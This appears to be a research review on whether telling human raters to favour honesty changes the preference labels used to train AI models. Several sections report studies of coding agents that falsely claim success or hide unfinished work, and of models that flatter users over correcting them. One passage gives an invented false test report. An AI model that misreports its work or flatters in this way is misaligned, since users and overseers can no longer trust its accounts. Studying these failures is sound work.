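# Do Honesty-First Instructions Change What Human Raters Prefer?

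## What is an honesty-first instruction, and how would one measure its effect?

An honesty-first instruction is a written rule requiring people who judge AI responses to put truthfulness and candour above helpfulness, style or apparent completeness. AI companies train their systems partly on the judgments of these people, who are usually called raters, annotators or labelers. If raters reward a confident falsehood over an honest admission of failure, training makes the system more likely to produce confident falsehoods. The rule is meant to prevent this, but few researchers have directly tested whether it does.

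### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The basic record, a preference label, shows which of two or more responses a rater judged better. Typically the rater sees a user's request with two responses side by side and picks one, sometimes on a scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture by Lambert, explains that companies collect comparisons because people can reliably say which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. Most developers then reduce the graded choice to a winner and a loser.

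*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single score. The difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. The language model then wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. At this stage the reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments, so any consistent bias in those judgments, such as a preference for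 confident wording, can carry over into the scores.

Before raters make any choices, the company and its data vendor agree on detailed written instructions for each task. Lambert notes that outsiders normally never see them. Some instructions are close to neutral. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about a person, participants picked the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions did not present more personalisation as better.

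OpenAI's guidelines for the final evaluation of InstructGPT were much more directive: "For most tasks, being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful." As an exception, raters were to rank a response higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which invites them to use some of the personal preference that the rule ranked below truthfulness and harmlessness.

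Ouyang and colleagues applied this ranking of values only in the final evaluation of InstructGPT. When collecting the training labels, they had raters put helpfulness first. An honesty-first rule for those labels therefore cannot have caused the model to become more truthful than its predecessor, as it did on several measures.

### Two reports of one failed test

Candour is easiest to pin down when an AI system describes its own work. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs software) to repair a function that reads dates. The agent changes the code and runs twelve tests. Eleven pass, and the one for leap years fails. Here are two possible reports of that same work:

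- **Candid report:** "I changed the date function and ran the twelve tests. Eleven pass. The leap-year test still fails, and I have not found out why."
- **False report:** "I changed the date function and ran the twelve tests. All of them pass. The function now handles every date, including leap years."

The second report is more satisfying to read, and a rater who judges by apparent completeness will choose it. An honesty-first instruction might read: "Choose the report that accurately states what the agent did and failed to do, even if the other looks more finished. Count a concealed failure as a false statement. Do not reward doubts that have no basis in the test log."

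Each of those sentences addresses a known problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, overstated success was by far the most common fault, sometimes even when the agent had made real edits and checks had passed.

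Concealment needs its own sentence because an agent can mislead without stating anything false. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and recorded which files they had opened. Of 774 incomplete reviews, 409 came with an explicit claim of full coverage and 213 simply left the gap out. Agents admitted the gap in only 152. A rule against false claims alone would give raters no reason to mark down those 213. (Both studies measured what agents write, and neither collected preference labels.)

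The last sentence of the sample instruction guards against the opposite error, excessive hedging. A hedge is wording that signals uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I am not sure", and it can be as inaccurate as a boast. The honesty scale in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a template for scoring AI responses, reserves its top grade for responses that are either correct and confident or precise about their uncertainty, and it gives no extra credit for vague caution.

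### Defining the effect

The two reports above form a matched pair, meaning that they differ in candour but are otherwise as alike as possible. The code is the same, the length is similar, and neither has better formatting. Without that matching, raters might prefer the candid report only because it was shorter or clearer.

To measure the instruction's effect, a researcher would assign raters at random to one of two groups. One group works under the honesty-first instruction, the other under a neutral one, and both judge the same pairs with the left-right order shuffled. The effect is then a subtraction:

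effect = share of pairs the candid response wins under the honesty-first instruction − share it wins under the neutral instruction

Random assignment matters because raters differ in ways, such as programming skill, that could be mistaken for an effect of the rule. The neutral wording matters too, because a comparison with a helpfulness-first instruction like OpenAI's would measure the difference between two opposed rules, which is probably larger than the difference between an honesty rule and neutral wording.

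This design has a good precedent in other annotation work. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts of one task, marking tweets as hateful or offensive. The tweets and definitions were the same in every layout, but the share marked as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions. The experiment shows that a modest change to a labelling task can affect a trained model, and that random assignment can detect the effect. It isn't evidence about honesty rules, because it varied screens and question order.

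Preference labels are also noisy. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. This noise can hide an effect, though it does not create one. By the usual formula, a study needs about 170 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55%. The real number is higher because judgments by the same rater resemble each other.

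### Why the test needs unwarranted hedges

If candid responses win more often, raters may have become better at recognising honesty, or they may have started choosing whichever response sounds more cautious. Matched pairs cannot separate these explanations because the more cautious response in each pair is always the one raters should choose.

Control pairs can help show whether raters prefer honesty or just hedging. In a control pair, the agent has succeeded and all twelve tests pass. One report states this plainly. The other adds that the leap-year case may still be broken, though the log shows that it works. A rater who follows the instruction properly should choose the plain report, because the hedge in the other is unwarranted.

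Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under the neutral instruction the candid response wins 40 of 100 matched pairs and the unwarranted hedge wins 30 of 100 control pairs. Under the honesty-first instruction, candid wins rise to 55. What that rise is worth depends on the control pairs:

| Invented result | Candid wins (matched pairs) | Unwarranted hedge wins (control pairs) | Gap | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
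|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Honesty-first, raters favour caution | 55 | 45 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Honesty-first, raters favour honesty | 55 | 32 | 23 | 0.59 | 0.17 |

If wins for unwarranted hedges rise from 30 to 45 percent, they have risen as much as candid wins, and raters have learned to favour caution. If they rise only from 30 to 32 percent, the net gain is 15 minus 2, or 13 points. Detecting that net gain takes about 425 independent judgments for each kind of pair in each group, far more than detecting the 15-point rise in candid wins alone.

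The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates two things that a raw score mixes together. Sensitivity (d′) is a rater's ability to tell warranted candour from unwarranted hedging, and response bias (c) is a general lean towards one kind of response, whether or not it is warranted. Let H be the share of matched pairs in which raters prefer the candid response, and F the share of control pairs in which they prefer the unwarranted hedge. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of zero means raters cannot tell the two cases apart. A positive c means they are reluctant to choose cautious wording, and a negative c means they lean towards it.

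The simple gap is easier to read than d′, but it can mislead when shares are very high or very low. A 10-point gap corresponds to a d′ of 0.25 when the shares are 55% and 45%, but 0.61 when they are 95% and 85%.

Research on fake news shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Bad News is a browser game in which players spread misinformation to learn its tricks. Early evaluations judged it a success because players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes studies that measured general suspicion of headlines separately from the ability to tell true from false. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. In one of the two exceptions, all participants saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it. When Seabrooke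 and colleagues swapped the sets for some participants, in a smaller study of 150 people, neither measure changed significantly.

Sensitivity can improve without a change in bias, though. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested a course on spotting AI-generated images. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, and the shift in bias was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the training set held 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, which might easily have taught people to answer "AI" every time.

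An experiment closer to AI responses suggests that raters may well react to hedges themselves. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people judge an AI system's moves in a puzzle from its messages alone. When the messages gave precise descriptions without hedges, people accepted 79% of correct moves and 57% of wrong ones. When the researchers added hedges to about half of the wrong moves, people accepted only 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of correct ones. But when the hedges followed the system's poor estimate of its uncertainty, people accepted 60% of correct moves and 50% of wrong ones, a smaller gap than with no hedges. Deciding whether to accept a move is, however, a different task from choosing between two responses.

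### Where an instruction can fail

An effect near zero does not show why the instruction failed. *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility* (Siswandari and Xiong, 2015) summarises a model by Wogalter and colleagues in which a warning must get through the receiver's attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation, and a blockage at any stage can prevent compliance. A driver who understands "no left turn" knows what to do, but a rater who understands "choose the honest report" still has to work out which report is honest. The instruction can therefore fail at four steps: the rater has to notice it, understand it, be willing to follow it, and identify the honest report.

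The rater may not have read the rule, perhaps because it sits in a long document that they skimmed a week ago. In that case, no later step can make the rule affect their ratings.

**The rater may misunderstand the instruction.** Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Raters may also interpret "honest" differently, and one who takes it to mean "modest" will reward every hedge. Control pairs would expose this misunderstanding, but repeating the question would not, because such a rater answers consistently.

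**The rater cannot tell which response is honest.** Without the test log, the two reports on the date function are equally believable. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that said it had repaired a database. The user learned this was false only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors. A rater who has only two paragraphs of text cannot run that kind of check and has little to go on except tone.

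**The rater sees which response is honest and still prefers the other.** This is a failure of compliance, the degree to which choices follow the instruction whatever the rater thinks of it. To distinguish it from a failure to spot the honest response, a researcher can ask after each choice which report was more accurate. If the rater names the candid report but voted for the other, a better test log would not fix the problem.

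## What do raters choose when nobody tells them to favour honesty?

The effect of an honesty-first instruction is the difference between how often candid responses win with it and how often they win without it. The instruction can add little if raters already choose the candid report in 80 of 100 matched pairs, but if they choose it in only 20, it could matter even if most raters ignore it.

Nobody appears to have measured how often raters prefer an honest report of failed work when they haven't been told to favour honesty. In studies of other kinds of answers, people slightly disfavour hedged answers, strongly dislike refusals, and usually prefer a well-explained correction of a user's mistake to flattery.

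Few of these raters worked without any instruction. Several studies reuse HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic, whose crowdworkers had to pick the more helpful response. A baseline from those labels therefore reflects an instruction to favour helpfulness.

### Hedges in early preference data

The best-known count of hedges in preference labels, now dated, comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). Zhou, Hwang and colleagues wanted to know why the chatbots of 2023 sounded so sure of themselves. From model outputs, they collected 76 expressions of certainty ("I'm certain it's") and 105 of uncertainty ("I'm not sure, maybe"). They then looked for both kinds in four public datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model, and compared the preferred responses with the rejected ones.

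Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of chosen responses and 5.02% of rejected ones. Since every pair has one chosen and one rejected response, responses that expressed uncertainty were chosen about 47% of the time, which is a small but real lean against them.

Expressions of certainty were also slightly less common in chosen texts (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%), which is not what we would expect if raters simply liked confidence. When Zhou and colleagues compared the kinds of wording pair by pair, plain statements did slightly better than emphatic ones, and hedged statements did worse than both. They concluded that the labels show a bias against uncertainty but no bias for certainty. An experiment in the same paper suggests that emphasis adds little because a plain statement such as "It's Nouakchott" already sounds certain. In a trivia game, people relied on an AI's plain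 statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the AI hedged, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time.

The open reward model ranked the wordings in the same order, with wider gaps. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, emphatic wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86.

The human figures don't necessarily show that raters dislike honesty. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so some of its labels may not be human choices. A more serious problem is that counting phrases doesn't show whether the doubt was warranted or the answer was good. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, the emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. If hedged answers in the preference data were also worse, raters who cared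 only about correctness would have rejected them more often even if they didn't mind the hedging. Matched pairs of answers that differ only in hedging would remove this ambiguity, but the datasets were not designed to include them.

### Corrections and flattery

A response that corrects the user is candid in a different way, and it competes with a response that agrees. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human labels reward sycophancy, the habit of seeking a user's approval at the expense of truth. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a model of the raters' choices:

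P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though in some checks an authoritative tone was stronger. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

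For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that the model Claude 2 gave each of being true. "Sound can travel through a vacuum" was among the easiest, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" among the hardest. Crowdworkers compared a response that corrected the misconception and gave an explanation with one that endorsed it, and five people judged each pair. They could not search the web or otherwise check facts. The false response was also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

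Raters usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, and in a fair share of pairs they preferred the convincing falsehood. They were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so wounded pride can't explain those preferences. More likely, they could not tell which response was right, and a rule to favour honesty would not have changed that.

Two often-quoted percentages from this work describe a reward model, not people. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering response above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the truthful response higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering response higher 45% of the time. This matters when building matched pairs, because an honest response may lose for being curt.

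A recent and much larger analysis makes the preference for agreement look weaker and less general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how far each response validated the user's claims and whether those claims deserved validation. They applied the grader to three sets of preference labels. Their measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

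| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers picking the more helpful response, as if they had written the request | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website voting on model responses | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a project on diverse values | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

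Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters leaned more towards agreement on valid factual claims, where agreeing is right, than on invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its voters leaned furthest towards validation when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the annotation set-up explains part of the difference. A website visitor may pick the response they like, while an annotator in a study of values may judge more deliberately. If so, changing the instructions might also change the labels. But the three projects also differed in their raters, prompts and models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions.

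### People who say they value facts

Raters may not need an honesty rule if they already care about accuracy, and when asked directly, they say they do. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, crowdworkers first scored how important various qualities of AI responses were to them and then held several conversations. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Each rating is for a single response, but participants saw the answers to a prompt side by side, so the ratings closely resemble preference labels.

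Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. Participants gave factuality a mean importance of 88.7 out of 100, just below helpfulness at 89.6. Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who put more weight on a quality also gave higher ratings to responses that had more of it. Most people scored nearly everything as important, so the researchers compared each person's priorities with that person's own average. They measured each quality by computing a feature of the response's text.

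On average, raters' stated priorities made no detectable difference to their ratings. Raters who ranked a quality one standard deviation higher gave the text measure of that quality only 0.09 rating points more weight (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). Length, which wasn't in the survey, had a far larger association with ratings. Responses one standard deviation longer got 5.56 more points.

The text measures are too crude to show that this is hypocrisy. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, so a response full of wrong dates would score very well. It also had almost no relation to how factual participants said their chosen response was, although longer responses did seem more factual to participants.

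Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, other participants' average impression of the model behind each response. The coefficient rose to 0.93, so people who cared more about factuality did give relatively higher ratings to models that others found factual. When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as factuality with creativity, there was essentially no link (−0.06).

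This result is evidence against the idea that people have little insight into what they reward, since poor insight should have kept the link weak under any measure. It does not rule the idea out, because part of the improvement may simply reflect that an average over many people is less noisy than a score for one text. Participants also recorded their impressions only of responses they had chosen, and models that did well on one quality tended to do well on all of them. Context may matter too, since length counted for more in conversations about controversial topics, and a single list of priorities cannot capture such shifts.

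None of these measures shows whether a response was true. PRISM supports the claim that people who value factuality reward responses that other people see as factual, but those impressions can be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite work by Hosking and colleagues in which people judged assertive responses more factual than they were. Many raters would probably agree with an honesty-first instruction, but they may believe they already follow it.

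### Refusals

The PRISM ratings also offer weak evidence about how raters respond to admissions of failure. A one-standard-deviation increase in refusal phrases or AI disclaimers went with a score 2.14 points lower, while scores barely changed with cautious wording. This is an association in data from older models, and a controlled experiment provides much clearer evidence.

For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 599 people in the United States to judge an AI system's responses to 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. Some responses were correct answers, some were fabrications the researchers produced for the same questions, and the rest were refusals worded "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly so. Each participant saw only one kind of response to each question.

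The researchers divided participants into five groups. One group saw no refusals among the 18 responses, two groups saw 2, and two saw 4. In each pair, one group got refusals without a reason, and the other was told that the system had not found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. After each response, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They also rated accuracy on a similar scale, unless the response was a refusal.

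In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false answers, and least with refusals. The published averages imply a satisfaction score of roughly 3.0 for false answers, while refusals without a reason scored much lower, at 1.23 when they were rare and 1.24 when they were frequent. Giving a reason raised the score for rare refusals to 1.91. The score for frequent refusals rose to 1.41, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

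Nahar and colleagues correctly stress that people preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. But the mean accuracy rating was 3.50 and the gap between correct and false answers was about 0.82, which puts false answers near 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants therefore suspected, at most, that these answers were false. The experiment does not show that people prefer an answer they know to be false, and it provides no evidence about raters who have the means to check.

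Participants disliked refusals, but their overall ratings of the system's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness did not differ detectably between the five groups. The exception was people who showed a strong need for definite answers on a short questionnaire. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. Refusing also did not make the system's remaining answers seem more accurate than those of a system that always answered. Preference labels, though, depend on raters' reactions to individual responses.

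These ratings are only indirect evidence about preference labels, because participants judged responses one at a time and never chose between a refusal and a fabrication. All the questions also had known answers, so raters could reasonably have expected a competent system to answer them.

### Honest failure against false success

An experiment could settle the baseline for coding agents and similar systems by showing people an honest report of a failure next to a false claim of success about the same work and asking them to choose. A search found no such experiments from 2025 or 2026.

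We can't infer how raters judge failure reports from the results on hedges and refusals, because the three kinds of response give the user different things. A hedge still gives the user an answer to act on, such as "The function probably handles leap years", and whether "probably" is warranted depends on the odds. A refusal gives no answer, so a rater who marks it down may be objecting to that and not to the candour. A failure report usually comes with work attached. In the invented example of the date function, the user gets the same code whether the report is true or false, and the false report adds only a mistaken belief. A test log can also show which report is true.

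On that reasoning, the refusal study probably overstates how heavily raters would penalise a candid failure report. But it could also understate the penalty, because bad news about one's own project may disappoint more than an unanswered trivia question, and a rater who has no log may have no reason to doubt the claim of success.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study in subject matter, but its human annotators had no free choice. It tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for instance because an attachment was missing or a program had crashed. Under ordinary instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses, and annotators marked 74.9% of responses as useful. When the models had to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, false claims of success fell to 0.8% and responses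 marked useful rose to 98.8%.

So an honest report of a failure can be useful, at least to annotators who know what happened. These annotators saw the record of the failure and a list of the evidence that a real success would have required, and they scored responses with a fixed rubric that credited partial help. Nobody asked them which response they would rather have received, so their scores are not preference labels. The instructions that varied were given to the models, not the annotators.

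Developers object to false reports once they catch them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used an AI system to extract 16,118 episodes from real programming sessions in which a developer corrected or pushed back against a coding agent. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Because the sample includes only episodes where the developer objected, it leaves out every false report that a developer believed, and those are the ones raters would choose in a comparison.

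Developers' wishes are less clear-cut. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey, sorted what developers want from coding agents into categories, one of which combines candid communication with showing what the agent does and asking instead of guessing. 35% of respondents raised something in that category when asked about agents working autonomously, and 13% did when asked about one thing they wanted. In response to the second question, 60% wanted correct work and related kinds of reliability. As with PRISM, these are stated wishes, not choices between responses.

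Evidence from automated judges suggests that seeing the work itself may matter more than how the report is worded. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three AI models decided whether to accept code changes written by agents. The judges saw one of three versions at random: the code alone, the code with the agent's closing message, or the code with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. Replacing the unrelated message with the real one changed the rate at which the judges accepted bad code by between −1.22 and +0.73 percentage points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from chance. Human raters may be easier to sway, especially those who cannot read code quickly.

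To test whether raters who choose a false success claim are deceived by it or prefer it, researchers could borrow a design from a computer-use benchmark, Li, Cao and colleagues' *PersonaCUABench* (2026). Its simulated users rate their satisfaction when an agent hands over its work and, on tasks that change something on a website, rate it again after seeing what actually changed. These users are AI models playing roles, so their ratings are not evidence about people. Human raters could follow the same two steps, choosing from the reports alone and then choosing again after seeing the log. If a rater dropped the false claim at the second step, that would show they had been deceived, while keeping it would show they preferred it even knowing it was false.

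## Does changing the instruction change the labels?

Nobody appears to have tested an honesty-first instruction against a neutral one on the same AI responses, though raters' usual choices leave plenty of room for such an instruction to make a difference. In the closest experiments, people changed which of two options they chose when researchers trained them in a rule or showed them the relevant numbers. Rewording the question had a weaker and less reliable effect. These experiments used a simple driving game, and none of the rules concerned honesty.

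### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. These two rankings can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose a user asks for a biography of a little-known chemist. One response fills a page but includes two made-up dates. The other gives three facts and says that it has nothing more. A rater who puts helpfulness first could reasonably choose the full page, but a rater who puts truthfulness first should choose the three facts.

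Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their evaluation order, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, reflected what they cared about. They kept helpfulness first in training because the alternative raised design problems that they left for later. A model can put truthfulness and harmlessness first by refusing some requests, but it may then start refusing innocent ones too. The right amount of refusal also depends on how risky the application is. Any developer considering an honesty-first rule for training labels has to choose between keeping helpfulness first and dealing with these problems.

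We can't tell from the change of priorities how much the order matters, because OpenAI did not have two groups of raters judge the same responses, one under each order. The final evaluations compared finished models, whose outputs differed from most of those in the training comparisons. OpenAI also revised its instructions in other ways during the project, as the researchers gave feedback and fixed confusing passages. If raters chose truthful responses more often in the evaluations, the new order could be the reason, but so could better responses or clearer guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instruction sets affect labels and models.

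Ouyang and colleagues suspected that one of their instructions to raters had backfired. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning an awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, and suspected this was partly why InstructGPT sometimes gave long, evasive answers to simple questions. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately and then listed several possibilities, including the obvious one. Raters may have rewarded hedges in general, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

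If they were right, an instruction related to honesty changed the labels enough to make the finished model worse. But this is only a suspicion, because they did not collect comparison labels without the instruction.

### The missing trial

A search of computer science preprints from mid-2024 to late 2026 found no randomised comparison of honesty-first and neutral instructions for people judging AI responses. The search could have missed a trial published only in a journal or on a company's website, and companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

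Two recent papers report similar experiments but randomise something other than the instruction. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) randomly assigned participants in two user studies to one of four versions of an assistant, which gave different weight to accuracy, independent judgment, agreement and validation. This design can show how people react to a more or less flattering assistant, but not whether an instruction would change their reaction, because the participants' instructions did not vary.

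The other paper, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), is about a phrase now common in research writing. It uses UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The dataset's builders had AI models write 256,000 responses, each under a principle drawn at random: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, stating one's confidence accurately, or harmlessness. Each principle came in about eleven wordings, and the dataset records which principle applied to each response. Because the principles were assigned at random, differences between the groups are effects of the instruction. But the builders gave the instruction to the models that wrote the responses, and GPT-4, not people, rated them.

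A company could randomise its human raters' instructions in the same way at little extra cost, since it already pays them to judge responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are prominent at that moment. An instruction that brings truthfulness to mind could therefore change which response a rater prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable when one response is clearly better, so an instruction may matter most in close or ambiguous comparisons.

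The remaining evidence is indirect, and its strength varies a good deal:

1. The most informative experiments are those of Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They randomly assigned people to different training, displays or questions and compared the resulting choices.
2. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, also used random assignment, with many more people in each group than most of the driving-game experiments had. But they told participants what their choices were for and gave them no rule to follow.
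3. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares ways of labelling real AI responses, but several things changed at once.
4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, analysed the reasons raters gave for their choices. They had no comparison group, so this is the weakest evidence of the four.

### Teaching people a rule in a driving game

A program that learns from preference labels relies on an assumption about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, the program learns the wrong preferences. Researchers usually respond by looking for a better assumption. In a paper revised in April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead asked whether they could get people to choose in a way that fits the assumption.

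Participants learned a game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, including how many points each object and type of terrain was worth, and practised driving. Then they saw pairs of short paths and picked one from each pair. The researchers tried to steer them towards one of two rules for choosing. Under the partial return rule, the better path earns more points within the part shown, while under the regret rule, it departs less from the best possible play.

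The two rules can disagree. Suppose that each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and the goal earns 50, and that the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In this invented example, both paths last three moves:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Picks up a coin and ends 11 moves from the goal | Drives straight and ends 7 moves from the goal |
| Points so far (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
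| Best possible final total | 37 | 40 |
| Points lost through poor choices (regret) | 3 | 0 |

Partial return favours A, because −2 is more than −3. Regret favours B, because a driver who starts down path A can no longer reach 40. The rules also allow for some randomness in people's choices. Each one turns the difference between the paths into a probability, using an S-shaped function called the logistic:

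P(A chosen under partial return) = logistic(−2 − (−3)) = logistic(1) ≈ 73%

P(A chosen under regret) = logistic(0 − 3) = logistic(−3) ≈ 5%

The researchers measured how closely people followed a rule by scoring how surprising each choice would be if people chose by that rule. A choice that the rule gives a 90% chance scores 0.11, and one that it gives a 10% chance scores 2.30. A lower average score means people followed the rule more closely. As a second check, the researchers counted how often people picked the path that the rule ranks higher.

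**Showing the numbers.** In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Each person judged 35 to 50 pairs. All three groups answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers. Even so, each group that saw numbers moved towards the rule those numbers came from. Differences of this size would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01), on a Mann-Whitney U test of the surprise scores and a Fisher's exact test of the second check.

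A similar display for the two reports on the date function might show the number of failed tests beside each report. This would help a rater identify the honest report without any instruction to prefer it. The driving game suggests that information alone can change choices. But the researchers could calculate the right numbers only because they had set the points themselves, and developers rarely have a comparable measure of honesty.

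In the second experiment, the researchers taught one group to calculate partial return and another to calculate regret. Participants worked through a detailed example and practised with feedback, then judged 50 pairs without seeing the numbers. Each group had ten people, as did an untrained control group. Both trained groups followed the rule they had been taught more closely than the control group did (p < 0.01 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares judgments of the same pairs).

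The wording of the question changed along with the training, so some of the gain may come from the wording. In a later experiment, the researchers changed only the wording and found a small effect, so training probably accounts for most of the gain.

Because raters rarely judge exactly the examples they trained on, the researchers trained new groups in the driving game and had them judge paths in a spaceship game with different scenery and points. The ten people trained in partial return still followed it more closely than their control group (p < 0.01). The ten trained in regret scored slightly worse than the control group.

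Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue limited the effect of training people to judge by regret. Regret is harder to work out, and people trained in it reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already chose largely in line with regret. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them. An honesty rule may have either problem, because checking a report against a log takes effort and raters who already value accuracy may have little to change.

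Changing only the question is the closest match to adding a one-line honesty instruction. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved choices towards partial return, but the effect was small (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making moved choices towards regret, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

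The researchers then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. They again tried two reworded questions, with ten people in each group. Neither significantly shifted choices towards its intended rule. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to how well each path turned out, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

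| What the researchers changed | Rule they aimed for | People (changed / control) | Did choices move towards the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
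| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) |
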